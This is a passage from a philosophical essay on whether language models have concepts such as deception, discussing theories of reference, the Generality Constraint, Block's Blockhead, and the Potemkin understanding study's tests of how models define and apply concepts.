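Many model judges have had neither kind of training and are just general-purpose models prompted to look for deception. For Butlin, this would be like opening a tin with a screwdriver. But pretraining might already have produced a state with the right function, since predicting the next line of a novel or a trial transcript often depends on who has deceived whom. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can lead a model to pursue a new goal without any change to its parameters, and that this selects activation patterns that serve the goal. This probably isn't selection in the relevant sense, because a single run of the network doesn't involve testing patterns, keeping those that succeed and discarding the rest.

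Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the states with content in agents belong to the base model, to a planning component or to the whole system over time. They also warn that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. For example, training might select a state that tracks a mixture of evasive wording and talk about money, because that mixture predicted the reward. Such a state would refer to something in the world, but it would not be the concept *deception*.

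### Identical copies

On all these views, what a state represents depends on how it came to exist. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that this has absurd consequences. Suppose developers fine-tune a language model, A, on dialogue, but A is already so good at dialogue that none of its parameters change. The resulting chatbot, B, is identical to A. On Butlin's view, B could understand language but A could not. If people then copied both models many times, some copies would understand language and others would not, even though all had identical parameters.

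Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. They imagine a network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. They conclude that its states would represent nothing, because nothing in its history would make some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

Identical things can refer differently. Burge's patient has the same body in both communities but thinks about a different disease in each. The difference between A and B is odd because it has no practical effect, since both would give the same verdicts when used as judges. A supporter of teleosemantics can accept this, because the theory is meant to explain what counts as an error, and the parameters already explain which verdicts a model will give. But someone who wants to know how far to trust a judge then needs evidence about its behaviour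 as well as a theory of its reference.

Søgaard also describes the opposite case, in which two models have the same history but differ internally. Both are trained on "Benny slams the door" and later complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on a connection between slamming and doors, and the other on a connection between Benny and doors. Søgaard thinks that the first model understands the sentence better and that a theory based only on external history cannot explain why.

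### Second-order similarity

A third kind of theory explains reference by the structure of a model's states. A map represents a region partly because the distances between its symbols correspond to the distances between places. The symbol for a town need not look like the town. Similarly, the relations among a model's vectors for colour words may match the relations among the colours, even though the vector for "red" isn't red. This match between relations is second-order similarity, as opposed to the first-order similarity of two things that share a property, such as being red.

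Here is an example with invented numbers. The middle column shows how different two colours look to people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the distance between a model's vectors for the two colour words.

| Pair | Perceived difference | Distance between vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and orange | 20 | 0.10 |
| Orange and yellow | 25 | 0.15 |
| Red and yellow | 40 | 0.22 |
| Red and blue | 70 | 0.38 |
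| Orange and blue | 80 | 0.42 |
| Yellow and blue | 90 | 0.50 |

Both columns put the six pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation (a measure of agreement between two orderings, from −1 to 1) is 1. If a researcher lost the labels on the four vectors, there would be 24 ways to put them back, and only the correct one would give a correlation of 1. Swapping the labels "red" and "blue" lowers the correlation to −0.43. Swapping "red" and "yellow" lowers it only to 0.71, because these two colours have similar places in the structure.

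### Translation without a dictionary

Søgaard's evidence comes from studies that match the structures of different systems. Language models for different languages arrange their vectors in similar ways, and so do models with different designs. Researchers have also found that language models are similar in structure to computer vision models, databases of facts and recordings of brain activity. Larger and better language models tend to be easier to match with these other systems.

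The most striking result is the extraction of bilingual dictionaries from word vectors alone, which Piantadosi and Hill also cite. In one method, a network maps the English vectors into the space of the French ones, and a second network is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from real French ones. The two networks are trained against each other. Once the second network can no longer distinguish the two sets, the French vector nearest to the mapped vector for "dog" should be the one for "chien". Søgaard bases an argument on this result.

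1. If language models learned only syntax or inferential relations, nobody could extract bilingual dictionaries from them in this way.
2. Researchers have extracted such dictionaries.
3. So language models have learned more than syntax and inferential relations.

The first premise is doubtful. The method compares relations among English words with relations among French words. If speakers of the two languages draw similar inferences, that could be enough to match the words. For example, the method could pair "dragon" with the German "Drache" because people tell similar stories about dragons in both languages, even though there are no dragons for either word to refer to. A successful match therefore doesn't show that the words refer to anything.

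Matches with vision models are better evidence, because those models trained on photographs that real dogs helped to produce. But these matches still connect one model's vectors to another's, and the researchers, not the models, make the connection. Søgaard calls reference relative to another representation of the world "weak" and reference to the world itself "strong", and claims evidence only for the weak kind.

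### One structure, many domains

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that applies to any theory based only on structure. Given enough objects, we can define relations among them that have whatever structure we like. So if we know only that some things have a certain structure, we know little more than how many of them there are.

Søgaard replies that we are not free to choose the relations on the model's side, because a standard measure fixes the distances between vectors. Models also contain many relations that people can interpret, such as the relation between a kind and its members. This blocks the most extreme version of the objection, but it doesn't settle which things in the world the distances correspond to. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that several networks of physical properties could have the same structure. If the six road distances between four villages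 were 20, 25, 40, 70, 80 and 90 kilometres, the vectors in the table would match the villages as well as they match the colours.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples that described the position of the 1 as north or east. The model could then identify south and west, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. The model evidently had a structure relating the four directions and needed only a few examples to apply it to the grids. But since it could also apply the structure to rotated grids, the structure alone did not determine which direction "north" referred to.

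Nicholas Shea has proposed a way to choose among the domains that share a system's structure. A correspondence matters only if the system is sensitive to the relations among its own states, the corresponding relations in the world are important for its task, and the correspondence directly explains how the system succeeds. By this standard, the states of a model that mixes paints correspond to colours, even if four villages happen to have the same structure. Søgaard thinks language models meet these conditions, and cites studies in which models with more closely matching structures performed better.

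This answers the objection about villages, but it brings functions back into the theory, because we have to know what the system's task is. If a model's task is only to predict text, we still can't tell from structure whether its states concern colours or words for colours.

### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? | Some defenders |
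| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| 2. Inferential meaning only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3. Internal structure | Yes | Yes, through models of the world that match its structure | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4. Chains of communication | Yes | Yes, through the history of words | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Only after learning from human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
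| 6. Both sources | Yes | Yes, through internal structure and external history | Søgaard |

Some of these labels are too simple. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of meaning, which is a weaker claim than denying that models have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't restrict reference to chatbots. In the 2023 version of their article, they already allowed that some models could refer to things in limited domains without human feedback, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes.

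The sixth position is attractive because different concepts seem to need different explanations. Søgaard suggests that structure fixes the reference of colour concepts, while chains of communication fix the reference of names. *Deception* fits neither account well, because it has no obvious place in a space of similar qualities and nobody introduced the word as a name for a particular object. For a model judge, its reference more plausibly depends on how people use the word and on what training selected the judge's states to track.

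### Referential profiles and the limits of text

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to treating reference as a link between a single word and a single thing. When people use the word "Paris", they can draw on a profile that includes ways of describing the city, distinguishing it from Paris, Texas, and correcting false claims about it. Rhee argues that models acquire numerical versions of such profiles from text, and that the context determines which parts become active.

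A profile helps to explain how a model uses a word correctly once the word has a reference, but it doesn't replace theories of what gives the word its reference. Two people with very different profiles of Paris can refer to the same city, and someone whose profile of Gödel actually fits Schmidt may still be referring to Gödel. A profile is therefore closer to a conception than to a concept. Rhee accepts that a model's reference ultimately comes from human dealings with the world.

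Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how well any system can work out what a speaker means from the words alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical situation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once we know the words is

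H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when we also know the context, and the second is what the context adds to the words. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of identifying the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. For example, if a sentence leaves four meanings equally likely, H(M | U) is 2 bits and the inequality holds only when p is 1/4, which is what blind guessing achieves.

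Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which omitted a pronoun. They estimated that no system could identify the intended pronoun from a single line more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule that chose the pronoun in the line if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the activations of six models did little better.

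These results concern what a speaker means on a particular occasion, so they do not show that a model trained on text cannot refer to water. A person who saw only one subtitle would face the same limit. Current models usually receive more than one line, and everything else in the prompt counts as context.

The limit matters for language models used as judges. Suppose two sellers send buyers the same false message about a car's brakes. One knows it is false, and the other believes it because the garage said so. If both kinds of seller are equally common, a judge that sees only the message can't distinguish deception from honest error with better than 50% accuracy, however good its concept of deception is.

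## Having a concept as a set of abilities

Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can refer to elms by deferring to botanists. On an ability account, whether this person has the concept *elm* depends on what they can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong version of this view, in which concepts are abilities rather than images or words in an inner code. A weaker version allows that concepts may be inner words, but holds that having one consists in being able to do certain things. Stainton and Viger (2000) draw a similar view of language from the philosopher Michael Dummett. On this view, to understand a sentence is to be able to use it correctly by the conventions of the language, and to grasp a word is to see what it contributes to many sentences.

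### Which abilities?

Psychologists often test whether someone has a concept by checking whether they can sort cases. A child who has the concept *dog*, for example, should be able to separate dogs from cats. But nobody can sort every case. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, points out that some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and that others might look so much like cats that we could never tell. If having *dog* required sorting them all, no human would have it. A sensible account therefore requires only that someone can sort good examples correctly under favourable conditions.

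Ruth Millikan put more weight on recognising the same thing when it appears in different ways. Someone who recognises milk as a white liquid, a taste, a sour smell and a word in a recipe can apply what they learned from one encounter to another. Millikan counted hearing about something as another way of encountering it, and allowed that someone could have such a concept through language alone. A model judge would show a similar ability if it recognised the same fraud in an email, a spreadsheet and a phone transcript, and used what it learned from the email to interpret the spreadsheet.

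Many philosophers also require the ability to think about a thing when it is absent. A sniffer dog can pick out the bags that contain explosives, but it may never think about explosives when there is nothing to smell. People can worry about a bomb that does not exist. They can also combine *bomb* with other concepts, for example by wondering whether a bomb could fit inside a violin.

These abilities don't always go together. A physicist can think about neutrinos without being able to pick one out, while the dog sorts bags better than its handler does. An ability theorist can require different abilities for different concepts. Sorting seems important for *red*, but there are no things to sort under *and*.

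### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans stated the requirement of recombination in 1982, and philosophers now call it the Generality Constraint. Let T(Fa) mean that the thinker can think that a is F. For any individuals a and b and any properties F and G,

if T(Fa) and T(Gb), then T(Ga) and T(Fb).

Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is asleep. The constraint is still demanding. Someone who has ten thoughts, each ascribing a different property to a different thing, must be able to think all 100 combinations if they all make sense.

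According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that nothing counts as a concept unless the thinker can recombine it freely. But recombination doesn't determine which concept a thinker has. A model acting as a judge might combine the word "deception" with everything else it can talk about and still apply the word to every false statement. The concept it has may then be *falsehood* rather than *deception*.

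Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, distinguishes weaker and stronger ways of meeting the constraint. Patrick Butlin illustrates them with an animal that can represent that a fruit is green and that a bug is blue. It meets the constraint weakly if it would represent a blue fruit on seeing one. It might never think of blue fruit at any other time, and it might be unable to use the thought. For example, it might know that blue things make it sick, see that the fruit is blue, and eat it anyway. It meets the constraint strongly only if it can combine *fruit* and *blue* without seeing a blue fruit, perhaps when searching for one on a tree where it has seen only green ones.

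A language model's prompt corresponds to what the animal sees. A model that reads about a dishonest dog and answers sensibly meets at least the weaker condition. Forming a combination that the prompt does not contain is better evidence that it meets the stronger one. For example, if asked how a garage with broken equipment keeps passing its inspections, the model might suggest that the garage deceives the inspector by borrowing working equipment for the day. Researchers can look for such cases in experiments on recombination.

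However, writing good sentences may not be enough, because something that can combine words freely may not be able to combine thoughts freely. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, tries three ways of justifying the inference from one ability to the other in people, and finds it much harder than it seems. Nicholas Shea, answering commentators in a *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, recommends looking at both the capacity to combine concepts and the computations that the combinations support. For example, if a model writes that a dog deceived a postman, we should also check whether it expects the postman to have a false belief.

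### Animals and infants

Animals and infants cannot tell researchers what they think, so nearly all the evidence about their concepts comes from what they do. In one kind of experiment, researchers reward an animal for responding when two pictures are the same, and then show it pairs of pictures it has never seen. If it still responds correctly, it has probably learned more than a list of pictures. Researchers often measure how long infants look at an event, because infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them.

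Carruthers (2012) argues that the well-motivated versions of the Generality Constraint support the view that even invertebrates have genuine concepts. Someone can accept this on the basis of behaviour and still treat the same success as weaker evidence in a language model, because the model, unlike a bee, may have been trained on the answers to its test.

### Fodor on sorting and inferring

Fodor thinks most English-speaking philosophers of the twentieth century were wrong to hold that to have a concept is to be able to sort things, draw inferences, or both. He gives three arguments against this view.

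**Analyticity.** Fodor repeats the objection he made with Lepore, that there is no principled way to separate the inferences that belong to a concept from the rest. He adds that nobody knows what could make an inference belong to a concept. Philosophers used to say that *unmarried* is a part of *bachelor*, but Fodor knows of no reason to think that *bachelor* has parts. Nobody ever stipulated that bachelors are unmarried, either.

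The best reply is that an ability account must separate the abilities a concept requires from other abilities, but it need not do so by separating truths of meaning from truths of fact. Fodor allows that the required inferences might depend on ordinary facts, such as the fact that adult trees are more than an inch tall. An ability theorist could require the abilities that explain a thinker's other successes with the concept. Suppose that when people lose track of what a seller believed, they start to misjudge lies, honest mistakes and misleading truths. Tracking the seller's belief would then be central to their use of *deception*. But psychologists might find no such pattern for many other concepts, and the boundary between required and other abilities would then be vague.

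**Composition.** Fodor has an objection about sorting that is similar to his and Lepore's objection about brown cows, which concerned inference. Anyone who has the concepts *pet* and *fish* can think about pet fish, and Fodor argues that we could not explain this if having a concept required recognising good examples. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish but not of a pet or of a fish. Similarly, people recognise blue things best in daylight and night-flying things best at night, so being good at both would not make anyone good at recognising a night-flying bluebird, a species Fodor invented.

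An ability theorist can reply that only simple concepts require recognition. To have the concept *night-flying bluebird*, a person needs the simpler concepts and the ability to combine them, but doesn't need to be good at spotting the bird. Similarly, a judge that recognises ordinary deception and ordinary jokes might miss most deceptive jokes and still be able to think about them. Fodor could ask why recognition should matter only for simple concepts. One answer is that simple concepts need something to connect them to the world, whereas complex concepts can be connected to it through their parts.

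Fodor argues that explaining concept possession as an ability to sort things is circular. If dogs were the only things that barked, someone who had the concept *barker* but not *dog* could still sort dogs from other things perfectly. We could find this out by asking them about a silent dog or a barking seal. No such question can distinguish *triangular* from *trilateral*, because every closed figure with three angles has three straight sides, and vice versa. People who sort by angles and people who sort by sides would agree about every possible figure. Fodor concludes that sorting shows that someone has *triangular* only if they sort according to that concept, which they can do only if they already have it.

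Fodor makes a similar complaint about Peacocke's account of *and*. Someone might accept "p and q" exactly when they accept both parts because of a reflex or a rare disease. Peacocke excludes such cases by requiring that thinkers find the inferences compelling because of their form. But Fodor argues that recognising this form means recognising a conjunction, which already requires the concept *and*.

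Rey (2004) replies in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* that functional definitions, which Fodor himself pioneered, easily avoid this circle. A functional definition identifies an internal state by its causes and effects. For example, storing p and q separately might cause a system to store "p # q", and storing "p # q" might cause it to store p and q separately. The system can follow these rules without first interpreting the symbol # as conjunction, just as a calculator can add without looking up what "+" means.

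A similar reply works for triangles. Suppose one person identifies them by counting corners and another by counting sides. The two would agree about every figure under ideal conditions, but if we cover the corners of a drawing with coins, the person who counts corners will probably take longer or make mistakes. Rey also argues that Fodor's own theory of content is open to the objections Fodor raises against sorting. On that theory, the concept *triangular* refers to what triggers it, and closed trilaterals trigger every concept that triangles do. Fodor replies, as Stainton and Viger report, that something in the head distinguishes concepts that apply to the same things, but an ability theorist can say this too.

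Fodor proposes instead that a thinker has the concept *dog* if and only if they can think about dogs "as such". Being able to think about Granny's favourite animals is not enough, even if those animals are dogs, because one must be able to think of them as dogs. This is also an ability, but someone could have it without knowing anything about dogs. In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark object that Fodor's theory allows for a thinker who never acts. They argue that evolved creatures think in order to act, and that what their thoughts are about depends partly on what those thoughts help them do.

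Fodor's proposal also provides no way to find out whether a model can think about deception as such. He would reply that this is a question about evidence, which he thinks philosophers have confused with the question of what concepts are.

### Where Blockhead's answers come from

Two people can classify shapes in the same way even if one counts corners and the other counts sides. If the right behaviour is enough for having a concept, such differences can't decide whether someone has it. The standard test of whether behaviour is enough is Blockhead, Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies.

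In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine whose programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers.

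Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A capacity differs from a disposition, which is what a system would actually do. A paralysed person may have the capacity to answer a question but no disposition to answer it. Similarly, a model could be able to identify deception but refuse to accuse anyone because its developers trained it to refuse. Blockhead, however, has both the capacity and the disposition to respond sensibly.

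It would also judge all four deception cases correctly and talk sensibly about dishonest dogs. If having the concept *deception* were just being able to respond in these ways, Blockhead would have it. An ability theorist who rejects this result can say that the relevant ability belongs to the programmers. Block compares the machine to a player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that Jones can play chess well.

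Alternatively, an ability may count only if the right kind of process produces it. Block admits that he can't say much about what kind that is, but he says it need not resemble human thinking, since Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, offer a more specific answer. They distinguish competence, which shows in behaviour, from understanding, which concerns how a mind is organised. To understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related, and such a model usually makes the facts quicker to describe. Let L be the length of a description in bits. A model M compresses data D if

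L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D).

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the description of whatever the model does not predict. A lookup table saves no space, because it stores every case separately. If stories varied in 20 yes-or-no facts, a table of verdicts on deception would need 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576. The traditional definition needs only four of those facts and one rule. Queloz and Beckmann don't equate understanding with compression, though. A stenographer could shorten an astronomer's records without learning anything about the planets.

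The size of the table also matters when we apply Block's argument to real models. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He needs Blockhead only to be logically possible, so the table's size doesn't affect his argument. But a network with a trillion (10¹²) parameters could not store a separate reply for each conversation. If it responds well to a wide range of new conversations, it must be doing something other than looking up replies. It could still answer a particular test by lookup, since a table for the four deception cases needs only four entries.

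### Slips and missing abilities

People often misapply concepts they have. Fodor's example is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p, then q". Someone who has mastered the rule may still fail to recognise an instance in which p is 500,000 words long, which is a failure of performance rather than competence.

Excuses of this kind depend on assumptions about what happens inside the thinker. Block discusses Noam Chomsky's claim that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although boredom, limited memory and death prevent them from exercising it. Block points out that this claim requires us to distinguish the mechanisms that process language from memory and motivation. Similarly, someone who says that a model has the concept *deception* but failed to apply it because the transcript was too long assumes that keeping track of a long text is separate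 from recognising deception.

Such an excuse is worth little unless we can test it. Suppose a judge misses 30 of 100 misleading truths in transcripts of 40,000 words. Researchers who blame the length should predict that the judge will do much better with short excerpts that contain all the relevant facts. If it then misses only two, the length was probably the problem. If it misses 29, it probably lacks the ability to recognise misleading truths. The researchers should not add a reminder that true statements can deceive, because that might supply the ability being tested.

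Language models usually generate text partly at random, so researchers should also run the same prompt many times. If a model gives the wrong verdict in three runs out of 100, those three are probably slips, but 98 wrong verdicts would be too many to explain that way.

Queloz and Beckmann note that when someone succeeds in routine cases but fails erratically once the cases vary, people take this as evidence that the person doesn't understand. But slips can look erratic too, so it matters what the failures depend on. If a judge's errors increase with length or background noise, whatever the case is about, they are probably slips. If the errors cluster around true statements, the judge may have the concept of *lying* rather than the concept of *deception* its users want.

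### Three cases out of four

Most abilities come in degrees. Someone can speak French a little, fairly well or fluently. Queloz and Beckmann think understanding also has degrees of depth. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler found laws that could be used to predict them, and Isaac Newton explained why those laws held. All three had the concept *planet*, but Newton understood planets better than Brahe did, and this difference seems to lie in their conceptions.

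An ability theorist could say that having a concept comes in degrees, or that it requires enough of the relevant abilities, with no sharp line for what counts as enough. Even Fodor accepts that there may be no fact about whether a colour-blind person has the concept *red*.

On both views, a model that judges three of the four deception cases correctly does not have three-quarters of the concept. A model that guessed at random would get at least three right about 31% of the time, and one that called everything deceptive would always get three right. Which case the model misses and what else could explain its verdicts matter more than the number it gets right.

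| Case missed | What else could explain the verdicts? | A further case to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lie | Probably a slip, since no natural rule excludes only this case | The same lie with different names and goods |
| Honest mistake | The model calls everything deceptive, or follows Chisholm and Feehan | A seller who truthfully says that sound brakes are sound |
| Misleading truth | The model looks for false signals, such as a false statement or a bet that suggests a strong hand | A landlord who truthfully says that no tenant complained last month, when the flat was empty |
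| Poker bluff | The model looks for deception that is wrong | A lie that keeps a surprise party secret |

Researchers can also ask about the abilities behind a verdict. If a model doesn't classify the bluff as deception, they can ask it what the player wanted the opponent to believe. If it answers correctly but still denies that the bluff was deception, it can recognise an attempt to cause a false belief and may simply use the word "deception" more narrowly than the traditional definition does. If it cannot say what the player was trying to do, it may lack an ability that the other cases also require, and its correct verdicts on those cases may come from something simpler, such as a habit of checking whether the seller knew about the brakes.

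## Consistency between defining, applying and checking

To mark a model's verdict on the poker bluff, a researcher has to decide which verdict is right. A consistency test avoids this by comparing the model's answers with one another. If a model writes a story as an example of deception and later denies that anyone in it deceives anyone, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if we don't know which.

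### Three kinds of consistency

A model is consistent across paraphrases if it gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, such as "Did the seller deceive the buyer?" and "Is it true that the seller deceived the buyer?" Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested models' factual knowledge this way in 2021. Researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 200 of their tests five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of a test's runs gave that test's most common result.

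A model is consistent between defining and applying a concept if its verdicts fit its own definition. If it defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief but calls a seller's honest mistake deception, it is inconsistent.

The third kind of consistency is between producing something and later judging it. In an example from *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France. The same model might still reject the claim that London is the capital of France. The answers a model gives and the answers it accepts don't have to match exactly. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for a rational agent that prefers some answers to others but accepts them all as correct. Someone asked for an example of deception will probably think of a lie before an unmarried person wearing a wedding ring, but should accept both.

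### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of defining and applying concepts. It starts by arguing that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

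Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1},

which assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

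if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets every string in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation, f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every string in a keystone set right but its interpretation is not f*. Each string it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

Suppose, for example, that the traditional definition of *deception* is correct and that people misunderstand the concept in only four ways.

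| Interpretation of "deception" | Honest mistake | Misleading truth | Poker bluff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saying something false | Yes | No | No |
| Lying | No | No | No |
| Deceiving wrongfully | No | Yes | No |
| Causing any false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the traditional definition gives "no" for the honest mistake and "yes" for the bluff, so these two cases form a keystone set. But a model might judge both correctly and still call any transcript over 50,000 words deceptive if it contains a falsehood. The two cases can't reveal that mistake because no person in the table makes it.

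Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models and people can have the same interpretations. It would be enough if people could have every interpretation that a model can have.

### The test of 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues chose a correct definition as the keystone for each concept, because they trust that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from three domains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL.

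| Domain | Number of concepts | Examples | Source of the right answers for classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary techniques | 12 | Haiku, slant rhyme | The researchers |
| Game theory | 9 | Zero-sum game, best response | Economics PhD students |
| Psychological biases | 11 | Sunk cost fallacy, naive cynicism | Psychologists |

After defining a concept, a model had to use it in three tasks. The classification task was to identify whether something was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (near rhyme). The generation task was to write an instance that met extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". The editing task was to turn something into an instance or a non-instance, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

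The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, which is 211 of the 224 combinations of model and concept. They did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues measure this with a potemkin rate, the proportion of wrong answers after a correct definition. For classification they double it, because someone who guesses gets half the answers right:

potemkin rate for classification = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

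A rate of 1 then means that the model does no better than chance, and the overall rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Classification has the highest potemkin rate but the fewest wrong answers. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling the classification error rate inflates the results. But it then halves all three rates, which makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were. The conference proceedings version of the study gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which must be a mistake, since no model scored below 0.47.

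A definition alone may be too easy a keystone, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring four correct classifications. The proportion of cases in which a model then answered ten further questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40. Even 0.19 is well above the roughly 0.04 we would expect if every answer had independently had a 27.5% chance of being wrong. The errors therefore seem to have clustered in particular concepts or models, as we would expect if some of them were more than random slips.

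### Incoherence and the automated lower bound

A model that misapplies *haiku* might have a stable but mistaken idea of haikus, or it might have conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate prompt, each model then classified its own examples as instances or non-instances. The incoherence score is twice the rate of disagreement between the two steps. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, and the overall score was 0.22, a disagreement rate of 11%.

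Incoherence doesn't explain all the errors. Gemini 2.0 was inconsistent on fewer than 5% of its own examples but misclassified 27% of the researchers' examples. Its own examples may have been easier, or it may have had stable interpretations that differed from the researchers'.

A second automated test begins with a question from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. If a model answers correctly, it writes and answers five more questions about the same concept, then writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model grades the answers in a new prompt, and every unexpected grade counts as a failure. Overall, 31% of the grades were unexpected, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling.

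Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this rate is a lower bound on the true rate. If a model gives an answer as correct and then rejects it, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and they count both as misunderstandings. But if the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the test does not detect the mistake.

At most, this argument puts a lower bound on how often *something* goes wrong. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and independently gives 20% of its answers the wrong grade. It will reject

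0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

of its answers. At least one step goes wrong in 28% of cases, so 26% is indeed a lower bound on that. But it is higher than the error rate for the answers and the error rate for the grades, and doubling turns it into 0.52.

An unexpected grade also doesn't always come from misunderstanding the concept. The model may have written an ambiguous question or made an arithmetic error. Because the grading prompt requires completely correct reasoning, the model may also reject a correct answer that has a loose explanation. The tests behind the coherence score and the lower bound evidently measure different things. The LessWrong critique notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more coherent than other models but have similar lower bounds. For example, o3-mini has by far the best chance-corrected coherence of OpenAI's models in the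 study but a lower bound of 0.66.

### Misunderstandings, slips and disputed labels

Nobody gave people the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this only with a selection of examples. Whether a definition works as a keystone depends on how people learn and use definitions, and the critique points out that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. If so, definitions aren't keystones, and a model that can define a concept but not apply it may be misunderstanding it as a person might. Some of the tasks also look hard for people. One requires a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

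A fairer study would compare models and people concept by concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does this for grid puzzles based on 16 spatial and semantic concepts, although in some trials the models received text while people saw pictures.

Some of the labels in the Potemkin study are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided the label. In one post, a man worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the psychologists had to judge whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Mancoridis and colleagues do not report how often the psychologists agreed. The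 models misclassified between 31% and 41% of these cases but only 9% to 27% of the examples from game theory, where the right answers are much clearer. Disputed labels can't explain all of the models' errors, though, because computer programs checked the games that the models generated, and between 22% and 100% of each model's games were wrong.

Another problem is that the study's definition counts a single wrong answer as potemkin understanding, because the model's interpretation f must match the correct interpretation f* on every string. People don't meet that standard either. The definition also ignores the difference between competence and performance, and it assumes a model has one fixed interpretation, but a model may judge the same string differently on different occasions.

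Some failures to apply a concept probably come from lacking some other ability. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When completing a poem in this form, it chose "soft" to rhyme with "out", then correctly judged that the two words don't rhyme. Rhyme depends on sound, and the model works with tokens, so it may have had the concept of the rhyme scheme but been bad at finding a word that fit, just as someone can understand what a sonnet is without being able to write one.

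### Evidence from newer models

The models in the study are now well behind the best ones. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 32-concept test on current models.

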